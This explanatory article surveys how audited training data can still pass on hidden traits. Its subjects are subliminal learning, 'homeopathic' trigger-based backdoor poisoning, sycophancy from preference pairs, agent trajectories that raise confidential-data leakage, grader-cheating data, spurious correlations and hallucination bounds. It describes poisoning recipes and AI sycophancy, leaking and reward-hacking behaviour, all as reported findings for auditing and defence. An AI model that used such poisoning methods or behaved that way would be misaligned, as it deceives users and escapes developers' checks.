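The proof covers a student that takes one small training step and a teacher whose weights have changed. In the owl experiment, the student took many steps and the teacher was only given an instruction, without changing its weights, so the theorem does not fully explain the experiment.

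### Does the student need the same base model?

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different weights, so training a different model from the one that wrote the data seemed like a simple precaution. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small Pythia models that differ in controlled ways. Changing the model usually weakened the effect a great deal but did not always prevent it. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than any student in the control group, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had read their pretraining data in a different order, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though one of them gained 61 points.

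Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust even with a shared base. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest when the added set was of middling size, weak when it was very small or very large, and absent when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues later contradicted the last finding by getting transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters.

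Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained under Qwen's standard opening instruction mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instruction. Without an opening instruction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect is fragile. This finding matters more for testing than their other one, because a tester who leaves out one routine line of text can miss a preference that users will see.

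### What carries the preference

Numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested sentences instead. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model told to love a particular animal, paraphrased statements such as one about how microscopes use lenses. The researchers kept only paraphrases that another model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words linked to the animal. Training on these paraphrases made students 19 percentage points more likely to choose dolphins and 11 points more likely to choose eagles than students of a neutral teacher. The increase was less than three points for elephants and wolves, and the result for owls was not statistically significant.

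The dolphin-loving teacher then paraphrased insults about dolphins. The student still came to prefer dolphins, by 18 points. No person checked the paraphrases systematically, so slight changes of meaning may remain, but a second automated judge found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5% of them.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how this works. A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. The researchers found that the instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that training on the numbers the teacher writes gives the student a similar vector. When they cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing, the numbers it wrote lost nearly all their effect on students. Cancelling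 the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of its preference for cats.

A steering vector for cats makes a model talk about cats and also changes its choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. A content filter removes the mentions of cats but keeps the altered numbers. A student model trained on the filtered data can best reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which makes it talk about cats too. In another model, the same changes would have a different cause, or none, which would explain why transfer between models is weak. The account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to a Qwen model didn't make it favour those animals, and its students didn't learn to favour them either.

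Blank and colleagues accept that the explanation is incomplete, because the vector does not reproduce the whole effect in every model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often also become more likely to show related traits, so testing only for the teacher's preference can miss part of what the student learned.

### Finding the responsible numbers

Data attribution does not depend on the meaning of an example, so it might work where reading fails. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three models, with three target animals for each. EK-FAC, the approximate influence function, worked well for dogs in a Qwen model. Students trained on the 30% of lists it ranked highest favoured dogs as much as students trained on all the lists, and removing enough of the highest-ranked lists took the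 preference below its original level. EK-FAC separated the lists much less well for elephants in the same model. In Olmo 3, ranking whole lists had a measurable effect only for dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues could not explain these differences.

Hiding individual tokens from the training procedure usually worked better than deleting whole lists. The best tokens to hide were those that a teacher with a different favourite animal would have written differently. But finding them requires several such teachers for comparison, and computing influence requires answers that name the right animal. An auditor who doesn't know what the teacher passed on has neither the comparison teachers nor the answers.

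Egan and colleagues designed a method called STIFLE for that situation. The suspect teacher writes several datasets on different tasks, such as lists of colours, maths solutions and news summaries. The researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and record how its weights change. If the teacher has a hidden trait, every change should contain about the same amount of it, whereas the useful skills should vary from task to task. STIFLE therefore looks for a direction along which the changes are large on average but hardly vary. It does this by multiplying the average change by the inverse of their covariance matrix.

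Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of some skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly in the skill's direction. The variances are 0.02 and 10.67. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait is now the larger of the two.

In tests with animal preferences, removing the direction that STIFLE found eliminated the preference without harming performance on the tasks the researchers measured. When they exaggerated the preference by pushing the weights far enough along the direction, the model began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a person reading the answers could identify the trait. Someone has to read the answers because the method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. Egan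 and colleagues tested one model with 7 billion parameters, and its teacher had the same preference in every task. They have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

### Adding clean data to make poison work

A backdoor of that kind can depend on data that has nothing wrong with it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue number lists for users who introduced themselves as Michael. Without that instruction, the same model continued lists for users who gave another name or none. Every answer was a plain list of numbers.

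A student trained on 5,000 of the Michael lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 of the other lists to the same 5,000, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the prompts that didn't. A student trained on the Michael lists alone for as many steps still never answered in German, so longer training wasn't the cause. Training on 100,000 Michael lists alone produced at most 4% German answers.

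The name refers to the false homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy strengthens it. Clarke and colleagues found the effect in three other settings, none of which involves a teacher model.

| Behaviour when the trigger is present | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
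| Misreading the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The second row uses the outdated bird names from the earlier experiment, given when Michael asks, and its clean data gives current bird names to other users. The digits row uses a small image classifier. Its poisoned examples were the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner, labelled 7, so in this case an auditor could have seen the wrong labels. The clean examples were the same digits without the patch, correctly labelled.

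The misalignment result is smaller, but it concerns inoculation prompting, a precaution that developers deliberately use. They openly request a bad behaviour in the training prompts so that the model connects the behaviour with the request and doesn't show it otherwise. The researchers trained a model on answers that cheat a grading rule, each under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. After training on 970 such examples, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions under that instruction were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four fifths of the cheating examples with honest answers under a normal instruction, the rate under the original instruction rose to 15.7%.

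### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. Every Michael list has two features that could account for the German-speaking teacher's influence. It is a number-list task, and it mentions Michael. Let t be the share of the trait that the student connects with the task, and g the share it connects with the name. Training then looks for the t and g that minimise

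n_p(1 − t − g)² + q·n_c·t² + a·t² + c·g²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which contain both features and the full trait. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but no trait. The value of q ranges from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The last two terms penalize changes to the original model. In these terms, a is small because the model already represents the task strongly, so a slight adjustment is enough, while c is much larger because a name is a minor detail of the prompt.

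At the minimum, the slopes in both t and g are zero, which gives

n_p(1 − t − g) = (a + q·n_c)t = c·g

So t equals cg/(a + q·n_c), and the part of the trait that the student fails to learn, 1 − t − g, equals cg/n_p. These two and g must add up to 1. Solving for g gives the fraction of the trait that appears when an ordinary prompt mentions Michael, which the researchers call L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

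With a = 50, c = 1,500, n_p = 5,000 and q = 1, but no clean data, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. The student connects nearly all of the trait with continuing number lists, so no German appears when it answers an ordinary question. With 100,000 clean lists, the last term falls from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to about 0.76. The clean lists are evidence that the task alone does not go with the trait, so the student connects the trait mostly with the name.

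The match between 0.76 and 72% means little, because Clarke and colleagues picked a and c for illustration and L is not a percentage of answers. The formula's other predictions are better evidence. It predicts that clean data unrelated to the task, which has q = 0, should have no effect, and replacing the clean lists with general instructions did reduce the German answers to 0%. It also predicts no effect without the name, since the trait then has nothing to attach to, and removing the names from all the lists gave 0% in each of nine versions of the experiment. The researchers also found that the activations of a student trained only on Michael lists had shifted slightly towards German even for other names, though it never wrote in German. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift for Michael was about six times as large, and other names produced almost none.

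Two results don't fit the model. It predicts that no number of poisoned lists alone will teach German, but 50,000 were enough for the smaller Gemma-3-4b. With q = 1, it also predicts that the effect is strongest when half the data is poisoned, but in a set of 30,000 lists the effect peaked when about 30% were poisoned.

### Approving the parts without approving the whole

The Michael lists are D₁ and the other lists are D₂. An auditor who reads either dataset finds only numbers. If the auditor instead trains a test model on each dataset, neither model speaks German. In the notation used for the spam filter, P(D₁) and P(D₂) are true, and Q is true of both test models but false of the model trained on D₁ and D₂ together.

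So approving each example, or even each dataset, separately doesn't show that the mixture is safe. This problem goes further than rare poison, where there is at least something bad to find. Souly and colleagues found that clean data barely weakened a backdoor, but a reader could in principle have found the gibberish in their 250 documents. With the lists, none is bad by itself, and the harm depends on a contrast between lists that an auditor may have read months apart.

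This could happen without anyone planning it. Clarke and colleagues note that developers now train models on the outputs of several specialised teacher models. If the teacher for legal questions has an unwanted habit, its outputs could act as the poison, the legal subject matter as the trigger, and the other teachers' outputs as the clean data. The student model might then show the habit only on legal questions.

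### Sycophancy from ordinary preference data

Most of the data above came from experiments built to show an effect. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in the real training data of Olmo 3. They asked models factual questions and, when a model answered correctly, objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?". The 7-billion-parameter model abandoned its correct answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% after.

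Nothing in the preference data looks like a cause. A text search of about 260,000 pairs found 11 conversations in which a user corrects a fact, and the assistant doesn't give in to a mistaken user in any of them. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was the accepted one only 10.6% of the time, so the examples appear to favor disagreeing with mistaken users.

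The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the accepted answer and a very small one wrote the rejected answer. The developers chose this arrangement because the large model is better, but the large model also gives in to users 22.5 times as often. Preference training pushes a model towards whatever distinguishes accepted answers from rejected ones, which here included the tendency to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and training with the labels swapped produced a rate of 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of answer-writing models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the trained model's rate.

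Blank and colleagues deleted up to 60,000 pairs using Xiao and Aranguri's probe method, which had worked on harmful compliance in Olmo 2, but this did not reduce sycophancy. A random 75,000 pairs, 30% of the dataset, were enough to produce the full effect, so each pair apparently contributes a little.

### Harmful actions removed, and harmless data throughout

Agents learn from trajectories, which are records of the actions a model took to complete a task. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write about 1,000 trajectories in which the agent sometimes did harm, for instance by slowing down another program to free up a computer. The test was an office scenario in which an agent could leak confidential information. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 leaked it in 4.6% of runs before fine-tuning and 24.9% after.

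Gemini then deleted every harmful action from the trajectories. Training on what was left gave a leaking rate of 24.6%, so the filtering had almost no effect. Trajectories that Gemini wrote as harmless from the start gave 15.5%, and harmless ones by Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 11.0%. Dixit concludes that the intention behind the first set affected the whole trajectories, perhaps through the order of the actions or the wording of the commands, but did not test which. The leaking rates come from a single version of the scenario, and separate tests for scheming found none in any of the models.

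Even the harmless trajectories tripled the original rate, and an unrelated public collection of tool-use examples raised it to 7.3%. Dixit cites earlier work showing that fine-tuning on benign data can erode a model's safety training, though less than harmful data does. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* reports that harmless datasets can significantly increase harmful outputs. Anthropic found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

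### What a developer can check instead

The evidence for hidden transfer is uneven. Clarke and colleagues mostly tested two language models, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, on data they had constructed, and they didn't test pretraining. Most studies of subliminal learning measure a model's preference for animals. The studies of Olmo 3 and of agents are closer to practice, but each covers only a few models, and nobody has shown how often hidden transfer occurs in the largest systems.

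Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The Olmo 3 results support this, since the teachers' measured sycophancy predicted the student's fairly well when the data showed no sign of it. The record also needs to include the instructions the model received, because Gemini wrote both the worst and the less harmful of Dixit's trajectories. Testing the teacher is still a way of checking outputs, and it can miss a trait that nobody thought to look for.

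Developers could also make data from different sources look alike before mixing it, by removing names, templates and tags that show where an example came from. Clarke and colleagues propose this but have not tested it as a defence. Removing the names from their own lists worked, but they already knew that the name was the trigger. A developer would have to guess which features matter, and a teacher's style may still identify its work after all the labels are removed.

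A more direct approach is to audit the mixture that the model will learn from, but this requires training a model on it and questioning that model. Reading the whole mixture would not have revealed the German, because all 105,000 lists contained only numbers. Questioning the trained model would have revealed it only if a prompt mentioned Michael.

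## How does accurate, correctly labelled data teach the wrong rule?

A model can learn the wrong rule even when nobody has hidden anything in its training data. The spam filter that relied on "george" learned a spurious correlation from mail that people had sorted honestly. Checking the labels doesn't prevent this kind of mistake, as an example with round numbers shows.

### When the background is the better clue

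Suppose a developer collects 1,000 photographs, half of waterbirds and half of landbirds, to train a model to distinguish the two. An ornithologist has confirmed every label. The bird's shape indicates the correct label in 90% of the photographs. In the other 10%, the bird is distant or half hidden and looks like the other kind. The background indicates the correct label in 95%, because photographers mostly find waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

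In training, a model that classifies photographs by background scores 95%, and one that uses shape scores 90%. If the two clues fail independently, the background is right and the shape wrong in 9.5% of photographs (0.95 × 0.10), while the reverse happens in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90). When the clues disagree, the background is right about twice as often as the shape, so the most accurate rule for this data ignores the shape.

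| Photographs | Accuracy using background | Accuracy using shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, or held-out photographs like it | 95% | 90% |
| Backgrounds chosen at random | 50% | 90% |
| Correlation reversed | 5% | 90% |

An auditor who checks all 1,000 labels finds no errors, and the wrong rule scores higher than the right one on held-out photographs from the same collection.

Discarding examples can create such a pattern even if nobody changes a label. For an experiment in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), researchers filtered a set of restaurant reviews, keeping only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. A model trained on the remaining 4,038 reviews learned to predict a positive verdict whenever "ambiance" appeared. The researchers did this deliberately, but a developer who filters data for some other reason could create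 the same kind of pattern by accident.

### Waterbirds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a real dataset much like the imaginary one. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

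A standard image classifier trained on this dataset, called Waterbirds, had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average stays high because it weights each combination by its share of the training data, so a model that got every waterbird on land wrong would lose only about 1.2 percentage points.

The classifier had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 exceptions, so its training results did not reveal the problem. It had apparently memorised the exceptions without learning to ignore the background. When the researchers stopped training early, before the classifier could fit all the exceptions, its average accuracy was still 93.8%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 6.7%, close to the 5% in the imaginary case.

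Some labels in Waterbirds are wrong, and later studies such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also use a corrected version. But correcting the labels doesn't remove the correlation between bird type and background, which comes from where Sagawa and colleagues pasted the birds.

### X-rays from different hospitals

A model can use any sign of where a chest X-ray came from to predict disease, just as it can use the background of a photograph to identify a bird. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana.

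A model trained on the Mount Sinai and NIH images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on the Indiana images. When the researchers tested it on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai and 0.733 on NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUROC of 0.861 for the two hospitals combined. Much of the 0.931 therefore seems to have come from telling the two hospitals apart.

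Zech and colleagues trained a second model to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the model could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image.

To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and varied the share of cases that came from each hospital.

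| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better the model did at the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the X-rays from there showed pneumonia. The labels were also imperfect, because software extracted the Mount Sinai and NIH labels from radiologists' reports and counted possible cases more liberally at Mount Sinai. But the experiment changed only the rates, so the imbalance was enough to produce the gap.

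A more extreme case arose early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers short of X-rays often took all their positive cases from one dataset and all their negative cases from another. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and colleagues at the University of Washington trained models on data assembled this way. According to the university's Allen School (2021), the models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but their accuracy fell by half on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that most affected the predictions highlighted text markers and the corners of the image, sometimes instead of the lungs.

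Models trained on a dataset from a single region also did worse on outside images, even though such a dataset seemed safer because its images should have differed less in irrelevant ways. DeGrave thought hospitals were unlikely to be using such models widely to treat patients, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Accurate records of the wrong thing

A model can also predict its labels well for everyone and still do the wrong job, because the labels measure something other than what the model is meant to find. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program was meant to find people with complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following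 year.

The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The program predicted cost fairly. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But the program understated Black patients' need relative to White patients'. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8.

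The difference arises because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill they are. Excluding race from the program's inputs did not prevent this.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer choice by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of those ranked highest by the model trained to predict costs, and 26.7% of those ranked highest by the model trained to predict chronic conditions.

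An auditor who checked the cost records against the insurance claims would have found the records accurate. Testing the program's predictions against the next year's costs would not have exposed the problem either, because costs were the wrong measure. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results, which the developers had not used as the label.

### Correct rewards and an ambiguous goal

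In reinforcement learning, a reward takes the place of a label, and it can be correct every time without showing which goal the developer intended. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. It earns points only for reaching a coin, which is worth 10 points and was at the far right of every training level.

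When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

In every training level, an agent earns the same reward whether it aims for the coin or for the right-hand end, so the rewards can't favour the intended goal of reaching the coin. In the bird example, the background was a better predictor than the shape, whereas here the two goals fit the data equally well, so something about the training procedure must determine which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was easier to learn.

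Sometimes it isn't clear which goal is right. In a maze game, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels makes this a mistake, since the developer might have cared about colour or shape.

More varied levels can remove the ambiguity. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in new levels. How much variety an agent needs depends on the game. In a maze where the agent had to find cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's location. Another approach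 is to let the agent keep learning in the new levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way pursued the coin even without rewards there.

### Incidental patterns in language-model data

The models in the cases so far each have one narrow task. Language models learn many tasks from many datasets, each with its own patterns of wording and formatting. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from these patterns. They call post-training "chunky" because developers assemble the data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour.

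Much of their evidence comes from Tülu 3, a model for which the Allen Institute for AI published all the training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one dataset of programming exercises. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code that nobody asked for. Nothing is wrong with using "elucidate" in a programming exercise, and someone who read only that dataset couldn't know how rare the word is in the rest of the training data.

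Another set of about 11,000 examples teaches the model to push back when a user is wrong. Around 250 of them ask questions with a false premise about an invention, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers correctly say that he didn't. Tülu 3 also learned to deny true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

Formatting can have similar effects. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the questions use LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data. Many of the answers in that dataset use SymPy, a Python algebra package that Tülu 3 can't run. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it made up the package's results and often got them wrong.

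The researchers found similar failures in the leading models of late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. It answered no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" in all 20 attempts, but never answered no in 20 attempts at "Is it true that 2+5=7?". Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers couldn't trace this failure to its source. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* offers a possible mechanism. It found that language models link sentence structures to subject areas, and that this link sometimes overrides what a sentence means.

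### Finding the failures and tracing them

To find such failures, the researchers built a search tool called SURF. It needs a description of the unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting a user who is right, but not of what triggers it. It works in rounds:

1. SURF picks up to five attributes from a long list, such as "the query is in Russian", and a language model writes a prompt that has all of them. It typically produces 360 prompts in this way.
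2. The model under test answers the prompts, and another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the unwanted behaviour.
3. Attributes from the highest-scoring prompts become more likely in the next round.

After up to about 20 rounds, SURF returns the 75 worst cases for each model and behaviour. When it searched for wrong contradictions, 52% of the cases from Haiku 4.5 were real failures, compared with 9% from the larger Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages aren't failure rates in everyday use, because SURF searches for failures. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions Claude gets in its apps, also made the failures much less frequent.

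A second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every answer. Given a bad answer, TURF finds the 1,000 training descriptions closest to what was wrong with it, then counts the kinds of prompt they were paired with. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 were paired with prompts written in formal, elaborate language.

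That count shows only that formal language and code occur together, so the researchers also tested two other behaviours by retraining models. Removing the 250 or so invention questions made a model less likely to deny true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. The models still rejected over 90% of false claims. In a simpler case, Tülu 3 often ended answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase found in more than 100,000 training examples, but a model trained without the phrase never used it.

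Murray and colleagues traced failures only to supervised fine-tuning data. Later preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, in ways they could not predict. Larger versions of Tülu 3, with up to 405 billion parameters, also learned these habits.

### What an auditor can fix

An auditor could reply that most of these problems were visible in the data. Cross-tabulation, which means counting the examples in each combination of label and feature, would have exposed them. For the 1,000 bird photographs, the table looks like this:

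| | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 475 | 25 |
| Landbirds | 25 | 475 |

The auditor can then rebalance the data by keeping 25 photographs from each cell. The background now predicts the label 50% of the time, while the shape still predicts it 90% of the time, so the intended rule is the most accurate. This discards 900 photographs, but the developer could instead keep them all and count each rare one 19 times.

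Rebalancing works when the auditor has identified the right feature. It closed the gap between hospitals in the pneumonia experiment and reduced Tülu 3's denials. Sagawa and colleagues used a related method that trains the model to do well on its worst group instead of on average. With early stopping, the method raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 6.7% to 86.0%, while average accuracy fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

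The auditor doesn't always need exactly the right feature. Sagawa and colleagues also trained models to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, few of whom were blond men. A standard model got 37.8% right on the worst group, and one trained with groups based on gender got 86.7%. When they replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant features such as glasses, accuracy on the worst group was still 78.9%.

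Some training data can't be rebalanced. If every COVID-19 X-ray comes from one dataset and every other X-ray from another, two of the four combinations of diagnosis and source have no examples to reweight, and the developer has to collect new data. Janizek says that the usual techniques for reducing spurious associations fail in this situation.

### Why the list of features has no end

A feature is anything a program could compute from an input, such as the colour of one pixel, the length of a sentence, or whether a photograph has both a pond and a cloudy sky. Nobody can tabulate them all, and even a small set of features can have more combinations than the dataset has examples. With k yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, there are 2ᵏ⁺¹ groups. The five features in the celebrity experiment gave 64 groups. Twenty would give more than two million, while the Waterbirds training set has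 only 4,795 images.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely. If a rule fits every training example, changing its answer for an input outside the training data produces another rule that fits equally well. A finite dataset therefore always leaves many possible rules, and an auditor can rule out only those that somebody has thought of or that the examples contradict.

Zech and colleagues missed such a feature at first, although they were looking for this kind of problem. A model could tell Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those taken on its wards without a single error. Pneumonia rates in the two groups were 32.8% and 41.1%, so knowing where an X-ray was taken could help predict the disease. The researchers noticed only when they went back to the images that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one kind stored its images with the colours inverted.

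Language models can make the auditor's list longer. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts, proposes surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require, and writes each one as a small test that a program can run on any text. This may well find patterns that a person would miss, but a pattern that neither the model nor a person proposes still goes unchecked. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that looks for the correlations during training instead, and reports better results than earlier methods on real fine-tuning tasks.

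An auditor also can't tell from a table of correlations which ones are spurious. A cloudy patch on the lung and a Mount Sinai token both predict pneumonia, and it takes medical knowledge to tell that only the patch is a sign of the disease. The auditor can't avoid this problem by removing every feature that predicts the label, because the model would then have nothing to learn from.

### Testing where the pattern breaks

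Testing a model on data from elsewhere can reveal a shortcut that nobody has identified. A new hospital has different metal tokens, scanners and patients, so many accidental patterns no longer hold there. Zech and colleagues didn't need to know about the tokens to see the AUROC fall from 0.931 to 0.815.

A lower score shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability of a deep learning model*, tested a COVID-19 model on a second set of patients from the institution that had supplied its training data, and its AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The model may have relied on a shortcut, or the second group's X-rays may have been harder to read.

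Passing one such test doesn't guarantee passing the next. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation* reports that a method that did very well on the worst group in ordinary Waterbirds lost about 34.7% of that accuracy when the researchers changed which species made up the rare group, even though the background was the same known problem as before.

Some shortcuts work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a model could learn to look for the tube. It might then score well on X-rays from hospitals around the world, yet miss the condition in an emergency patient who doesn't have a tube yet. To catch this, a tester would have to think of collecting X-rays of collapsed lungs taken before treatment.

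## Does a model trained only on true statements make only true statements?

Most pretraining text has no labels to check, but suppose an auditor checked whether its statements were true and deleted every false one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained on the rest would still produce falsehoods, and they prove a lower limit on how many.

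When a language model states a plausible falsehood, researchers call it a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### From writing statements to judging them

The proof links generating true statements to distinguishing true statements from false ones. It considers a finite set of plausible statements, divided into valid statements V and errors E. The training text comes from a distribution p, and because all of that text is true, p(E) = 0. The trained model generates statements with distribution p̂, so its error rate is err = p̂(E).

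Now imagine a test in which half the statements come from p and half are errors picked uniformly from E. Nobody trained the model for this test, but its probabilities can serve as answers. A statement x counts as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. Let err_iiv ("is it valid") be the share of test statements that this rule gets wrong. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

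The first correction, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second is δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of statements that the rule counts as valid. It is small when the model writes statements from T about as often as they occur in the training distribution, which is a weak form of calibration.

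For example, suppose each statement drawn from p gives the correct birthday of one of 1,000 people, chosen at random. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The training data covers 800 of the people, and the model has only the names of the other 200. If the model is calibrated, a fifth of its statements are still about those 200, with the birthdays spread evenly over 365 dates. Nearly all of these statements are wrong, so err is about 19.9%.

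In the test, each true statement about the 200 has a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the rule rejects it. These statements make up a fifth of the true half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. Since |V|/|E| is about 0.3% and δ is zero, the bound is 19.7%, just below the actual error rate.

The general proof works in much the same way. When the rule rejects true statements, the model has given each of them a probability below the threshold. A calibrated model must still put as much total probability on statements below the threshold as the training distribution does. There are too few true statements to take up that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

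### The singleton rate

A developer can estimate how often people missing from the data would come up, even without knowing how many there are. Alan Turing found that the chance that the next observation is new is roughly the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. This is because if we remove one statement from the data and treat it as the next observation, it is new only if it appeared once.

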